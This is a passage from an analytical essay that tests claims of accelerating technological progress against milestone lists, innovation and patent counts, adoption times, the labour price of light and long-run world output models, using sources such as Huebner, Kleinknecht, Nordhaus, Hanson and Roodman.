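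A hyperbola that becomes infinite at some date must fail before then, and it can't show what trend will replace it. Taken literally, Korotayev's equation for Modis's list puts the milestones after 1995 in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. If AI in 2023 was the first milestone after 1995, the trend has already broken, as Korotayev expected. Someone who wanted to defend the trend could instead count deep learning and CRISPR in 2012 and the first mRNA vaccines in 2020.

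Korotayev's forecast is also difficult to check, because he gives neither a rate for the slowdown nor a deadline. A major advance in AI in 2029 would support Kurzweil's forecast, but it wouldn't contradict a slowdown in the average pace over the following century.

### A forecast that anyone can score

World population is a useful comparison because everyone agrees on what to count. *Doomsday* (1960), by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, forecast that population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Korotayev says they meant that the old pattern of growth had to end, not that population could become infinite.

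As of early October 2026, the date is still five weeks away, but the extrapolation failed long ago. The 1960 formula calculates world population by dividing 179 billion by the number of years left raised to the power 0.99. Korotayev's simplified version divides 215 billion by the number of years left until 2027. The table compares both with United Nations estimates, in billions. The last figure comes from Selecciones (2026), a Mexican magazine.

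| Year | 1960 formula | Korotayev's version | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| February 2026 | about 240 | about 240 | 8.3 |

Writers disagree about when population left the curve. Korotayev says it did so in the early 1970s. But Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of the curve in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure to around 2000.

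The figures in the table account for most of the disagreement. In 1970, population was well above the 1960 curve, so growth could fall behind the hyperbolic pattern for two decades before population dropped below the curve. Korotayev's curve starts higher and passes close to the 1970 population, so the departure shows up sooner.

The earlier part of the trend is also open to dispute. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examined data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that population growth was exponential at first, gradually became faster than exponential, and accelerated again around 1700. But these disagreements are about which curve to fit, and no one can defend the forecast for 2026 by leaving some people out of the count.

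### Fixing the rule beforehand

A forecast of the next milestone needs a similar agreement, made before the predicted date, on who nominates events, how many nominations an event needs, how to date it and when to merge it with others. For example, a forecaster could promise to ask twenty historians and scientists in 2035 to each list the 25 most important events since the domestication of fire, and to count any event after 1995 that at least half of them name. The smartphone would then count only if at least ten of them named it, regardless of which curve the forecaster preferred.

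The waiting time is harder to choose. A panel that meets soon after an event will tend to overrate it, and one that meets a century later will be too late to help the people who wanted the forecast. One remedy would be to check whether earlier lists also favored recent events. If a list from 1975 gave as many places to the previous thirty years as the 2035 panel's list does, the recent entries on the 2035 list would be poor evidence of acceleration.

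The rule for merging events could decide the result by itself. The events in Modis's mid-twentieth-century milestone span at least twelve years, from the first nuclear weapons to Sputnik. His exponential forecast put milestones 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years apart. Even if events of the right importance had occurred at exactly those intervals, a compiler who grouped them the same way would have recorded one milestone and concluded that the acceleration had stopped.

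## What counts of inventions show about the pace of progress

In a list of several thousand inventions, no single entry can move the trend much, as it can in a milestone timeline. But the compiler must still decide what counts as one invention, and anyone using the list must decide whether to count all entries equally and whether to divide the total by population. Depending on these choices, researchers have found a long decline, waves about fifty years apart, or slow growth.

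### Huebner's nineteenth-century peak

The best-known count is by Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center. His paper *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) draws on *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), in which Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans list 8,583 important events. Huebner took the 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century, weighted them equally and divided the number per year by world population.

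In Huebner's count, the number of innovation events a year per billion people rose until the nineteenth century and fell throughout the twentieth. He fitted a bell-shaped curve to the yearly figures, adjusting for population growth, and the curve peaks in 1873. He projected that by 2024 the rate would fall below three, the highest level reached in the Dark Ages. He also estimated that humanity had already reached 85 per cent of economically feasible technology.

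The peak date is imprecise. The highest ten-year average in the data is around 1845. Huebner's formula gives 15.9 events per billion people in 1873 and 15.8 in 1900, so the top of the curve is almost flat for decades.

The 85 per cent is the share of the area under the curve that lies before 2004. Every bell curve encloses a finite area, so any such fit implies a limit to technology. Huebner argues that his data match a bell curve better than an exponential, but a rate that levelled off above zero would also differ from an exponential, and it would imply no limit.

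### More inventions, fewer per person

Suppose a list has 10 inventions a year when the world has one billion people and 20 a year when it has four billion. The total has doubled, but the number per billion people has halved, from 10 to 5. Huebner says the same happened with his data. The twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew proportionally more. His formula gives both figures:

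| Year | World population in billions | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.8 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 36 |
| 2024 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 23 |

The total number of events per year peaks around 1980, more than a century after the rate per person does. Even in 2024, when Huebner predicted that the rate per person would fall to its Dark Ages level, the formula gives about as many events as in the mid-1880s. In the *New Scientist* article *Entering a dark age of innovation*, Adler (2005) quotes Huebner making a similar point, that there would still be far more innovations per year than in medieval times.

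The events-per-person column measures how productive the average person is at inventing. The column of totals is more relevant to milestone timelines, which track how often major steps happen, because billions of people can use an invention that only a few people made. Huebner's falling per-person rate is therefore compatible with faster technological change in the world as a whole, at least until about 1980.

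World population may also be the wrong denominator for productivity. Modis (2005) argues in *Discussion of Huebner Article* that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population. If their share had fallen from 40 per cent in 1900 to 20 per cent in 2000, for example, the number of events per potential innovator would have dropped by about a quarter, compared with 62 per cent per person. A shrinking share could therefore explain much of the decline, but it would explain all of it only if the number of potential innovators had grown by just 40 per cent or so over the century.

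Huebner thought population was a cautious choice of denominator. World output per head grew 9.6-fold during the twentieth century while population grew 3.8-fold, so dividing by output per head instead would make the decline 2.55 times larger. He expected dividing by education spending to have a similar effect. A fall in inventions relative to such resources would mean that each invention needed more of them, not that inventions had become rarer.

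Huebner also tried to avoid the problem of poor, fast-growing countries by dividing the number of patents granted to US residents by the US population. That rate peaked in 1916 but did not fall steadily afterwards. Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting* that it had halved by 1985 and was back to 75 per cent of its peak in 1999. Huebner's graph partly hides the recovery because its last point is an average for the 1990s.

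In his review of the paper, the futurist John Smart used other official tables and found that patents per head had returned to 95 per cent of a 1914 peak. A participant quotes the passage in a MetaFilter discussion started by stbalbach (2005), *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*. This recovery is poor evidence of an approaching limit, but it isn't good evidence of renewed inventiveness either, because patent laws changed a lot over the period, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out.

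### What the chroniclers notice

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner had used "an arbitrary list of about 7000 events" with no basis as a measure of innovation. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to the fifteen short lists Kurzweil uses to defend his own chart. Huebner's list is hundreds of times longer, and Bunch and Hellemans did not compile it to support either man's theory.

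Smart accepted Huebner's findings but argued that more and more progress happens "under the hood", inside computing processes that people no longer notice as innovations. A modern car, for example, depends on a vast amount of computation in its design, supply chain and manufacture. A chronicler might record the car but none of the improvements in software. Huebner replied that it doesn't matter whether humans or machines innovate, and that anything chroniclers of technology fail to notice is probably minor.

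This reply is hasty, because thousands of minor improvements can together have a greater effect than one famous invention, and a count of famous inventions would miss them. But Smart offers no count of these hidden improvements. Improvements also went unnoticed in the nineteenth century, so his objection would explain the decline only if unnoticed improvements had come to make up a larger share of progress.

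Huebner, by contrast, thought the entries had become narrower in scope. He compared technology to a tree whose trunk and main branches people have mostly discovered, leaving the twigs and leaves. The book has 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, although only the first mission demonstrated the new technology. If recent entries are generally smaller, counting all entries equally understates the decline. But the shuttle entries are only about 4 per cent of the events that his formula gives for those years, so removing them would make little difference.

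The larger problem is that a reference book has limited space. If its editors gave every year of the twentieth century the same number of entries, the rate per person would fall by almost three quarters because population nearly quadrupled. Huebner's fitted total rises by only about 40 per cent between 1900 and 2000. Most of the fall in his rate therefore comes from population growth, and we can't tell how much the total would have risen with unlimited space. Recency bias would have the opposite effect, inflating the counts for recent years.

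A different list gives Huebner's rates some support. The Adam Smith Institute cites a 2012 comparison by Woodley that found a correlation of 0.865 between those rates and figures from Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. Murray compiled his inventory for another purpose, so Bunch and Hellemans's personal preferences are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But his inventory ends in 1950, when Huebner's fitted rate was still over 80% of its peak, so it cannot confirm the steep part of the decline.

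### The dispute over clusters

Other researchers used shorter lists to ask whether major innovations come in bursts. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had argued in 1939 that capitalist economies speed up and slow down in long waves of about fifty years, and that radical innovations start each upswing. Simon Kuznets objected the next year that nobody had shown that such innovations cluster in time.

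In *Stalemate in Technology*, published in German in 1975 and in English in 1979, Gerhard Mensch separated inventions from "basic innovations", the first commercial uses of fundamentally new products or processes. He found that the inventions were spread fairly randomly over time, but the innovations clustered in depressions such as those of the 1880s and 1930s. He reasoned that companies prefer to exploit existing technology while it is profitable and take risks on something radical only when profits fall.

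John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete challenged Mensch's data in 1981. They questioned whether his source was representative, how he had selected innovations from it and how he had dated them. Silverberg explains in *Long Waves* (2003) that Mensch had relied on a 1958 book by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, which was not meant as a representative sample and was more about invention than innovation. The distinction matters because Mensch's theory is about the delay between invention and innovation. A ten-year dating error could move an innovation out of a boom and into a depression.

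Even familiar technologies are hard to date. Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, mentions that one compiler may date the steamship to its first commercial success and another to its first Atlantic crossing. Robert Fulton's steamboat began carrying passengers on the Hudson in 1807, and two ships crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam power in 1838, a gap of more than half a long wave. But Kleinknecht found that most dates in the lists he compared differed by only a few years.

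Kleinknecht accepted much of the criticism of Mensch but thought the waves of innovation were real. To reduce the influence of any one compiler, he pooled three lists with 133, 158 and 170 innovations, counting each innovation once for every list it appeared in. He gives the total as 311 cases, but the three lists add up to 461, so 311 may be the number of different innovations.

Under this weighting, agreement between compilers counts as a sign of importance, but two of the compilers had already seen Mensch's list, so an innovation could count three times partly because Mensch had chosen it. Kleinknecht made a better check by leaving out Mensch's cases altogether, and he reports a similar pattern. He found little evidence of waves before the mid-nineteenth century and two waves after it.

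One of the three lists, by Haustein and Neuwirth, illustrates the later waves. The totals in the last column are the averages multiplied by the number of years. Boundary years belong to both periods.

| Period | Average number of innovations per year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | 0.86 | 18 |
| 1881–1901 | 1.76 | 37 |
| 1901–1927 | 0.81 | 22 |
| 1927–1962 | 1.44 | 52 |
| 1962–1972 | 1.27 | 14 |

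The first three changes are statistically significant by Kleinknecht's test, but the last is not. He also tested a separate set of about 1,000 breakthrough patents for 363 items, such as the addressograph and the zip fastener. The product patents showed the same waves more weakly, while patents for new processes showed a different pattern.

### Testing the clusters against chance

Even independent events form clusters. If major innovations occur at random with an average of 1.2 a year, about 30 per cent of years will have none and 12 per cent will have three or more. Some of the busy years will fall close together by chance. Statisticians call this kind of random process a Poisson process. Its variance, a measure of how much the yearly counts vary, equals the average.

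Silverberg objects that Kleinknecht's test assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which does not suit small yearly counts, and that it ignores the rising trend. He also warns that dividing a series into periods can pick out random highs and lows. Kleinknecht took his periods from economic growth and moved them 12 years earlier, because innovations seemed to lead the economy by 10 to 15 years. He got similar results with leads of 10 and 15 years, but choosing the lead this way still made a match with the waves somewhat more likely.

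Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, built a new series from the earlier lists and analysed it with methods designed for counts. They counted each innovation once, at its earliest date, so a popular innovation got no extra weight. The yearly counts varied more than a Poisson process allows, even after they fitted a trend. A model in which the underlying rate fluctuates at random fitted significantly better.

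They concluded that major innovations do cluster, but found no regular period and no sign that one cluster sets off another. This conclusion is weaker than Mensch's but more convincing, because it relies on neither his list nor periods chosen beforehand. It still depends on experts' opinions of what counts as a basic innovation, and pooling cannot remove that dependence.

de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, nevertheless reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years in counts for 1764 to 1976. They also used a Poisson method, but they fitted several cycles at once. The series covers only about three and a half cycles of 61 years, and the timing and size of each cycle can adjust to random bumps. The result needs a test on innovations after 1976 before it can outweigh the negative one.

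The trend is more useful than the clusters for judging acceleration. Silverberg and Lehnert found in 1993 that the rate of basic innovations grew by between 0.5 and 1 per cent a year, depending on the list. At that pace, the rate doubles every 70 to 140 years. World population grew by about 1.3 per cent a year during the twentieth century, so if the trend continued through the century, basic innovations per person declined, as did events per person in Huebner's much longer list.

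### Weighting patents by what came after them

Silverberg argues that innovations vary continuously in size, with many small ones and a few enormous ones, so the line between radical and incremental is arbitrary. If so, a count of the largest innovations depends heavily on where the compiler draws that line. The compiler could instead give each invention its own weight.

Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy did this with the wording of patents in 2021. They looked for patents that were unlike earlier ones but similar to later ones, on the theory that such patents introduced something new that others then took up. A program turns each patent into a list of weighted terms, with more weight for terms that were rare in earlier patents. It then compares the lists:

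importance = similarity to later patents ÷ similarity to earlier patents

A patent's importance is its similarity to later patents divided by its similarity to earlier ones. A patent that scores 6 for similarity to later patents and 2 for similarity to earlier ones therefore has an importance of 3. Patents in the top tenth by importance count as breakthroughs.

The number of breakthroughs per head of US population was high in the late nineteenth century, the 1920s and 1930s, and the years since the 1980s. Electricity and transport contributed most to the first period, chemicals and electricity to the second, and computers and communications to the third. The plain count of patents per head peaked in 1916 and was still below that level in the 1990s, so weighting the patents changes the result even though both counts are per head. The breakthrough count also gives some support to Smart, because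 much of its recent rise is in computing.

The method also has trouble with comparisons over time. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues explain in *Online Appendix to “Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run”* that they took patents since 1976 from the US patent office's website and older ones from Google's patent search. Scanning errors are more common in old documents, and technical language changes. To correct for this, they subtract each year's average score before choosing the breakthroughs. But if the average patent had become more or less important, the correction would remove that change too. The measure is therefore better at finding bursts of unusually influential patents than at comparing a typical patent of 1890 with one of 1990.

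Scoring patents by their influence on later wording has an advantage over Mensch's list, because nobody has to decide by hand which patents were important. A report by the Economist Group for the Swiss bank Pictet applied the same idea to scientific papers as well as patents, partly to avoid the limitations of counting patents or citations. However, influence on later wording is only one kind of importance. A fashionable term can spread quickly through patents whether or not the products change anyone's life, and inventions that nobody patents get no score.

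### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Citations offer another way to weight inventions. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, which measures whether later authors cite a work alone or together with the works it built on. Citing the work alone suggests that it has replaced its predecessors.

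Suppose ten later papers cite an article or something in its reference list. Six cite only the article, two cite both and two cite only the references. The score is the six minus the two that cite both, divided by all ten, which gives 0.4. It would be 1 if all ten cited only the article, and −1 if all ten cited both.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers, measured over the five years after publication, fell by 92 to 100 per cent, depending on the field. For patents, it fell by 79 to 92 per cent between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant. As with Huebner's events, the total and the average followed different trends, because the number of ordinary papers and patents had grown enormously.

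Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that errors in the data produced the decline. If a database is missing the reference list of the article in the example, the eight papers that cite it all appear to cite it alone, the two that cite only its references are no longer counted, and its score rises from 0.4 to 1. Holst and colleagues found many entries with missing reference lists among the older works, though most of the original documents had references. They also said that a plotting error hid these entries in the 2023 paper's graphs, although the averages still included them.

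A small share of faulty entries can change an average substantially. If a tenth of early papers wrongly score 1 and the rest average zero, the overall average is 0.1. If the faulty share later falls to a hundredth, the average drops by 90 per cent, to 0.01, even though the correctly recorded papers still average zero.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that disruptiveness still declines when they leave out works without references and use their critics' preferred data and measure. They also pointed out that the critics' dataset contained nearly three times as many papers without references as their own. The reply is a good answer to the claim that no decline remains, but a weaker defence of the original percentages. With millions of papers, even a tiny fall will be statistically significant, so the argument should be about the size of the remaining decline.

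Alexander Petersen and colleagues objected in 2024 that longer reference lists could also lower the score. The more works an article cites, the more likely it is that a later author will cite one of them as well, which counts against the article. Correct data alone would not answer this objection, because reference lists really have become longer, and this change in citation habits can be mistaken for a change in discovery.

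### Which results survive a change of method

Invention per person has declined since about 1900 in Huebner's list and probably in the basic innovations, but not in breakthrough patents, which had a new high period after 1980. Major innovations still cluster when a pooled list with equal weights replaces Mensch's, but the clusters no longer recur at fifty-year intervals. The fall in average disruptiveness depends on how researchers treat missing references, and even in the original study the number of highly disruptive works did not fall.

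The growth in the total is more robust, up to a point. The table shows the factor by which the yearly rate grew in each period, according to Korotayev's curve for Modis's milestones and according to Huebner's formula, with world population for comparison.

| Measure | 1850 to 1950 | 1950 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones, Korotayev's curve | 2.3 times | 2.7 times |
| Events, Huebner's formula | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
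| World population | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |

In the century before 1950, the rate of invention about doubled on both the long and short lists. The growth rates that Silverberg and Lehnert found for basic innovations would give a similar increase, between 1.6 and 2.7 times over a hundred years. The number of people also about doubled in that century.

After 1950 the milestone curve rises faster than before, while the total in Huebner's longer list hardly grows. This slow growth doesn't prove that technology stopped accelerating, because limited space in the book or Smart's hidden improvements could explain it. But the milestone curve for these years is based on very few events, and the thousands of entries in the longer list do not confirm it.

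## Adoption times, prices and output as alternatives to milestones

Even with a list of several thousand inventions, somebody has to decide what counts as one. A common unit could make that decision unnecessary, but it would have to measure the same thing at both ends of the timeline and not depend on the forecaster's opinion of which achievements are important. Researchers have tried measuring how long people take to adopt a technology, how much work a given task takes, and how much the whole economy produces.

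### Years until a quarter of the population uses it

Kurzweil himself proposed adoption time. He rejects extending the line on his log-log chart, but wrote in 2006 that it "may be valid" to extend a chart of adoption times on an ordinary time axis. *The Singularity Is Near* contains such a chart, showing how long six inventions took to reach a quarter of the US population: 35 years for the telephone, 31 for radio, 26 for television, 16 for the personal computer, 13 for the mobile phone and 7 for the Web.

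The unit seems to meet both requirements. A quarter of the population means the same thing in any century, and nobody has to judge whether television mattered more than the telephone. The forecast is also much less extreme than the one Drum got from the milestones. Between the telephone and the Web, the adoption time fell to a fifth in 115 years, so it halved about every 50 years. If that continued, an invention introduced in 2045, the year of Kurzweil's Singularity, would still need about three years to reach a quarter of Americans.

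However, an adoption time needs a start date as well as an end date. In *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003), the computer scientist Gisle Hannemyr starts counting when people had settled on what a technology was for. For the telephone he chose 1878, when the first switchboard let 21 subscribers in New Haven call each other. Before that, people had also used telephones to listen to concerts. For radio he chose the first commercial broadcasts in 1920, for television the end of wartime restrictions in 1945, and for the Internet the first commercial providers in 1989.

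The table combines his counts of American users with the size of the population.

| Technology | A quarter of Americans by about | Years from Kurzweil's start | Years from Hannemyr's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1910 | 35 (from 1876) | 32 (from 1878) |
| Radio | 1927 | 31 (from 1897) | 7 (from 1920) |
| Television | 1952 | 26 (from 1926) | 7 (from 1945) |
| Web or Internet | 1998 | 7 (from 1991) | 9 (from 1989) |

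Kurzweil and Hannemyr agree on the end dates to within about a year but disagree about the start dates. With Hannemyr's start dates, adoption does not speed up after the telephone. Kurzweil's 31 years for radio begin in 1897, when Marconi was still sending telegraph signals, but his 7 years for the Web begin with its public release. If he had treated the Internet like radio and started with the invention of packet switching in 1964, he would have got 34 years, almost the same as for the telephone.

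### Fifty million users

A more popular comparison counts the years until a technology has 50 million users. The usual figures are 38 years for radio, 13 for television and 4 for the Internet. Hannemyr found hundreds of examples in advertisements, speeches and scientific publications, most without a source. The earliest he could find was a graph in a 1997 report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The graph showed about 50 million American radio users in 1960, which would have been only 28 per cent of the population. Hannemyr's own count for that year is 149 million.

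In April 1998, the US Department of Commerce restated the graph in a sentence. It moved the start of the Internet from 1994 to 1993, when an early version of the Mosaic web browser came out, and counted Internet users worldwide, although the figures for radio and television were American. A report for the European Commission copied the result that October. A supplement to the *Observer* then changed "the Internet" to "the world wide web" and its adoption time from four years to just over three. An academic book that cited the *Observer* added the claim that all the figures were worldwide.

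In Hannemyr's data, radio, television and the Internet each reached 50 million Americans in less than ten years, and only the telephone took much longer, about 43 years. Measuring the time to reach a fixed number of users also makes newer technologies appear to spread faster, because the population has grown. Fifty million people were about 41 per cent of Americans in 1929 and 18 per cent in 1997.

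Hannemyr's start dates are also debatable. If the Internet's start is dated to Mosaic in 1993, his data give the same four-year figure as the Department of Commerce. The Internet may therefore have spread about twice as fast as radio and television, but there is no good evidence that it spread almost ten times as fast as radio.

### Wires, phones and apps

Adoption times would not be comparable even with the right start dates, because technologies differ in what people must build and buy before they can use them. In 1877, a household paid 20 dollars a year to lease two telephones that connected it to one other building, and somebody had to string a wire between the buildings. A person who installs an app today already has a phone, a mobile network and an electricity supply. The time spent building the necessary networks is therefore included in the telephone's adoption time but not in the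 app's.

The Internet itself had a head start of this kind. It already had about 400,000 American users in 1989, and in 1994 and 1995 several online services connected their existing customers to it. Three of these services, CompuServe, America Online and Prodigy, together had about 8 million subscribers.

ChatGPT is the extreme case. In early 2023, UBS analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users two months after launch, compared with nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram. People needed only a browser and a free account, and 100 million was little more than 1 per cent of the world's population. Kurzweil's standard of a quarter of the population is harder to meet. The Pew Research Center found in February 2024 that 23 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, which suggests an adoption time of a little over a year.

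That is still very fast, but it is the time people took to try a finished product on devices they already owned. Counted from 2020, when OpenAI released the earlier language model GPT-3, the time is nearly four years. The telephone's figure includes the spread of its wires, and counting the spread of computers and the Internet in the same way would give several decades.

### Better evidence that adoption has sped up

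Economists have better evidence than these short lists. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimates the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The lag averaged 47 years but varied widely between technologies and countries, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

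The method relies on the shape of the curve of a country's use of a technology over time. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* gives the example of landline calls, adjusted for the size of the economy, in the United States, Australia, Japan, Malawi, Pakistan and Burkina Faso. The curves look roughly like copies of a single curve, shifted sideways and up or down. A shift to the right means the technology arrived later, and a shift down means people use it less.

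A low figure in one year could come from late adoption or low use, but the shape of the curve over time helps to tell them apart, because use rises steeply at first and then levels off. A country with few telephones probably adopted them recently if its curve is steep, but adopted them long ago and never used them much if its curve is flat.

Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, applied this approach to 25 major technologies. They found that the adoption lags of poor countries had moved closer to those of rich ones, but that the gap in how intensively countries used the technologies had widened. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* extended both studies to newer technologies in computing, communications and sustainable energy. Across 31 technologies and 139 countries, adoption lags averaged 41 years and had declined, and developing countries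 used the technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries that were behind in using a technology caught up three times as fast with technologies developed since 1925 as with older ones.

These studies are more convincing than Kurzweil's chart because they apply one definition to every technology and estimate the arrival date from data on use. They are less reliable for recent technologies. If the data stop in about 2000, a technology invented in 1980 cannot show a lag of more than about 20 years, however slowly it is spreading. Kurzweil's log-log chart has a similar limit, because no interval on it can be longer than its milestone's age. The limit matters less in these studies if nearly every country has already adopted the recent technologies, as the title of Comin and Mestieri's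 paper suggests.

So technologies probably reach new countries faster than they did in the nineteenth century, but this doesn't mean that people invent things faster. Better shipping, trade and communications could shorten every adoption lag even if the number of major inventions per century stayed the same. The results also still depend on which 15, 25 or 31 technologies are chosen as major, although the economists don't have to assume that they are equally important.

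### The price of light

A better way to compare old and new technology is to choose a task that people have always wanted done and measure what it costs them. Nordhaus (1994) chose lighting in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* A wood fire and an electric lamp are very different inventions, but the light from both can be measured in lumens. One thousand lumen-hours is roughly the light that an old 100-watt bulb gives in 45 minutes.

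Nordhaus expressed the price in hours of work, which avoids comparing Babylonian money with dollars. (Researchers now use human working time to compare tasks for AI systems too.) The calculation is:

labour price = money price of 1,000 lumen-hours ÷ hourly wage

In 1800, that much light from tallow candles cost about 40 cents, and a worker earned about 7.5 cents an hour, so buying it took 5.4 hours of work. In 1992, a compact fluorescent lamp produced it for about an eighth of a cent, and the wage was about 10 dollars an hour, so buying it took less than half a second of work. The oldest light sources have no market prices, so Nordhaus estimated how long people needed to collect the fuel. He also measured the light from a wood fire at home and from an ancient type of lamp burning sesame oil.

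Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents his series back to 100,000 BC. These are some of the main values:

| Source of light | Hours of work for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Wood fire, prehistory | 58 |
| Lamp burning animal fat, Stone Age | 50 |
| Sesame-oil lamp, Babylon, 1750 BC | 42 |
| Tallow candle, 1800 | 5.4 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, 1992 | 0.00012 |

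The price of light fell about eightfold in the 3,550 years from the Babylonian lamp to the candle, halving roughly every 1,200 years. It then fell about 45,000-fold in 192 years, halving about every 12 years. This is strong evidence of acceleration, and it doesn't require judging whether the light bulb was as important as the oil lamp. It is also very unlikely to result from people forgetting old lamps, because a forgotten lamp would have to be better than the known ones to change the earlier trend.

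Nordhaus mainly wanted to test official price statistics. He estimated that a traditional price index for light overstates the growth in its price since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, and therefore understates the growth in output by the same factor. Over 192 years, the error is 3.5 to 3.8 per cent a year. Such an error can arise when statisticians track the price of candles, gas or bulbs instead of the price of light. Suppose a bulb costs as much to run for an hour as a candle but gives ten times as much light. If statisticians replace the candle with the bulb in their index without adjusting for the extra light, they record no change in price, although light has become 90 per cent cheaper.

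The unit is imperfect even for light, though its flaws are small relative to a 45,000-fold change. Lumens don't measure smoke, flicker or the risk of fire. Rising wages also lower the labour price, so part of the fall comes from higher productivity in the rest of the economy rather than from better lamps.

A bigger limitation is that the method can compare only different ways of doing one task. As Nordhaus points out, most of what people consume today includes things that nobody produced in 1800, and some that nobody had imagined. No amount of work in 1800 would have bought an X-ray or a live conversation across the Atlantic. One could compare the transatlantic telephone with a letter on a sailing ship, but somebody has to decide how much of a conversation a letter replaces.

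The measured rate of progress also depends on the task chosen. Lighting improved far more than most services did. A barber takes about as long to cut hair as in 1800, so a researcher who had picked haircuts would have found almost no progress. A fair measure would need to cover many tasks and weight each by its importance. These weights usually come from market prices.

### World output as a series of growth modes

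Economists can add wheat, telegrams and haircuts together by multiplying each quantity by its price. The total for the whole world, adjusted for inflation, is gross world product. Things that people spend more on count for more in this total, so no forecaster has to rank them.

Research on long-run acceleration moved from dates to quantities of this kind. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suggests that François Meyer may have been the first to propose a law of acceleration, in 1947. For human history, Meyer had only four dates at which development turned upward: 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The intervals are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each around two fifths of the one before. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues used population instead, and in 1998 Brad DeLong estimated world output back to one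 million BC.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used a modified version of DeLong's series to argue that the economy grows exponentially for a long time and then switches to much faster exponential growth. His preferred model has three such growth modes, with an extra parameter for each switch that determines how gradual it is.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it becomes the largest part |
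|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | Start of the data, 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's curve misses the data by an average of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. His closer fit is less impressive than it looks, because his formula has more adjustable parameters and can follow more bends in the data.

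Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the last. Hanson calculates that if the next speed-up is similar, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The narrow range comes from his choice of formula. A simple sum of four exponentials fits nearly as well and gives doubling times between about 18 days and 4 years. It also did better in a test that Hanson ran with data up to 1900. It predicted 35-fold growth in output in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his data, while the three-mode version predicted 22-fold.

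The timing of the next growth mode is even less certain. Hanson got dates of 1976, 1996 and 2072 by assuming that the industrial mode would increase output by as much as an earlier one had, and two of those dates had passed when he wrote. Another assumption gave dates between 2067 and 2120. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

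We can now check the three-mode version against another two decades of data. It implies growth of about 5.5 per cent a year in 2020, the average of the farming and industrial rates, because the two modes should contribute equally then. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 per cent a year. The allowance for new goods in DeLong's series would add roughly 0.7 points, still well short of 5.5, so the industrial speed-up has not come as early as the formula implies.

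Hanson also brings back a version of the equal-importance assumption. He forecasts the next mode by treating the change from hunting to farming, the change from farming to industry and, in some calculations, the growth of animal brains as comparable events. He can use output to measure the size of the first two, but his forecast still relies on a list of two or three milestones.

### Roodman's single curve

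Roodman fitted one rule to the whole period:

growth rate = *s* × output to the power *B*

Output grows exponentially at a constant rate if *B* is zero, and the growth rate doubles each time output doubles if *B* is 1. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes 68 per cent as long. Output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, so the following doublings would take about 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many would occur before about 2060.

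The full model also has a term for steady gains or losses and a random shock at every moment. A shock has lasting effects because it changes the level of output, which affects all later growth. For example, an epidemic could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Because the shocks are random, Roodman can calculate the probability of different histories instead of a single path. In his preferred version, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. His other published versions give 2041 and 2060.

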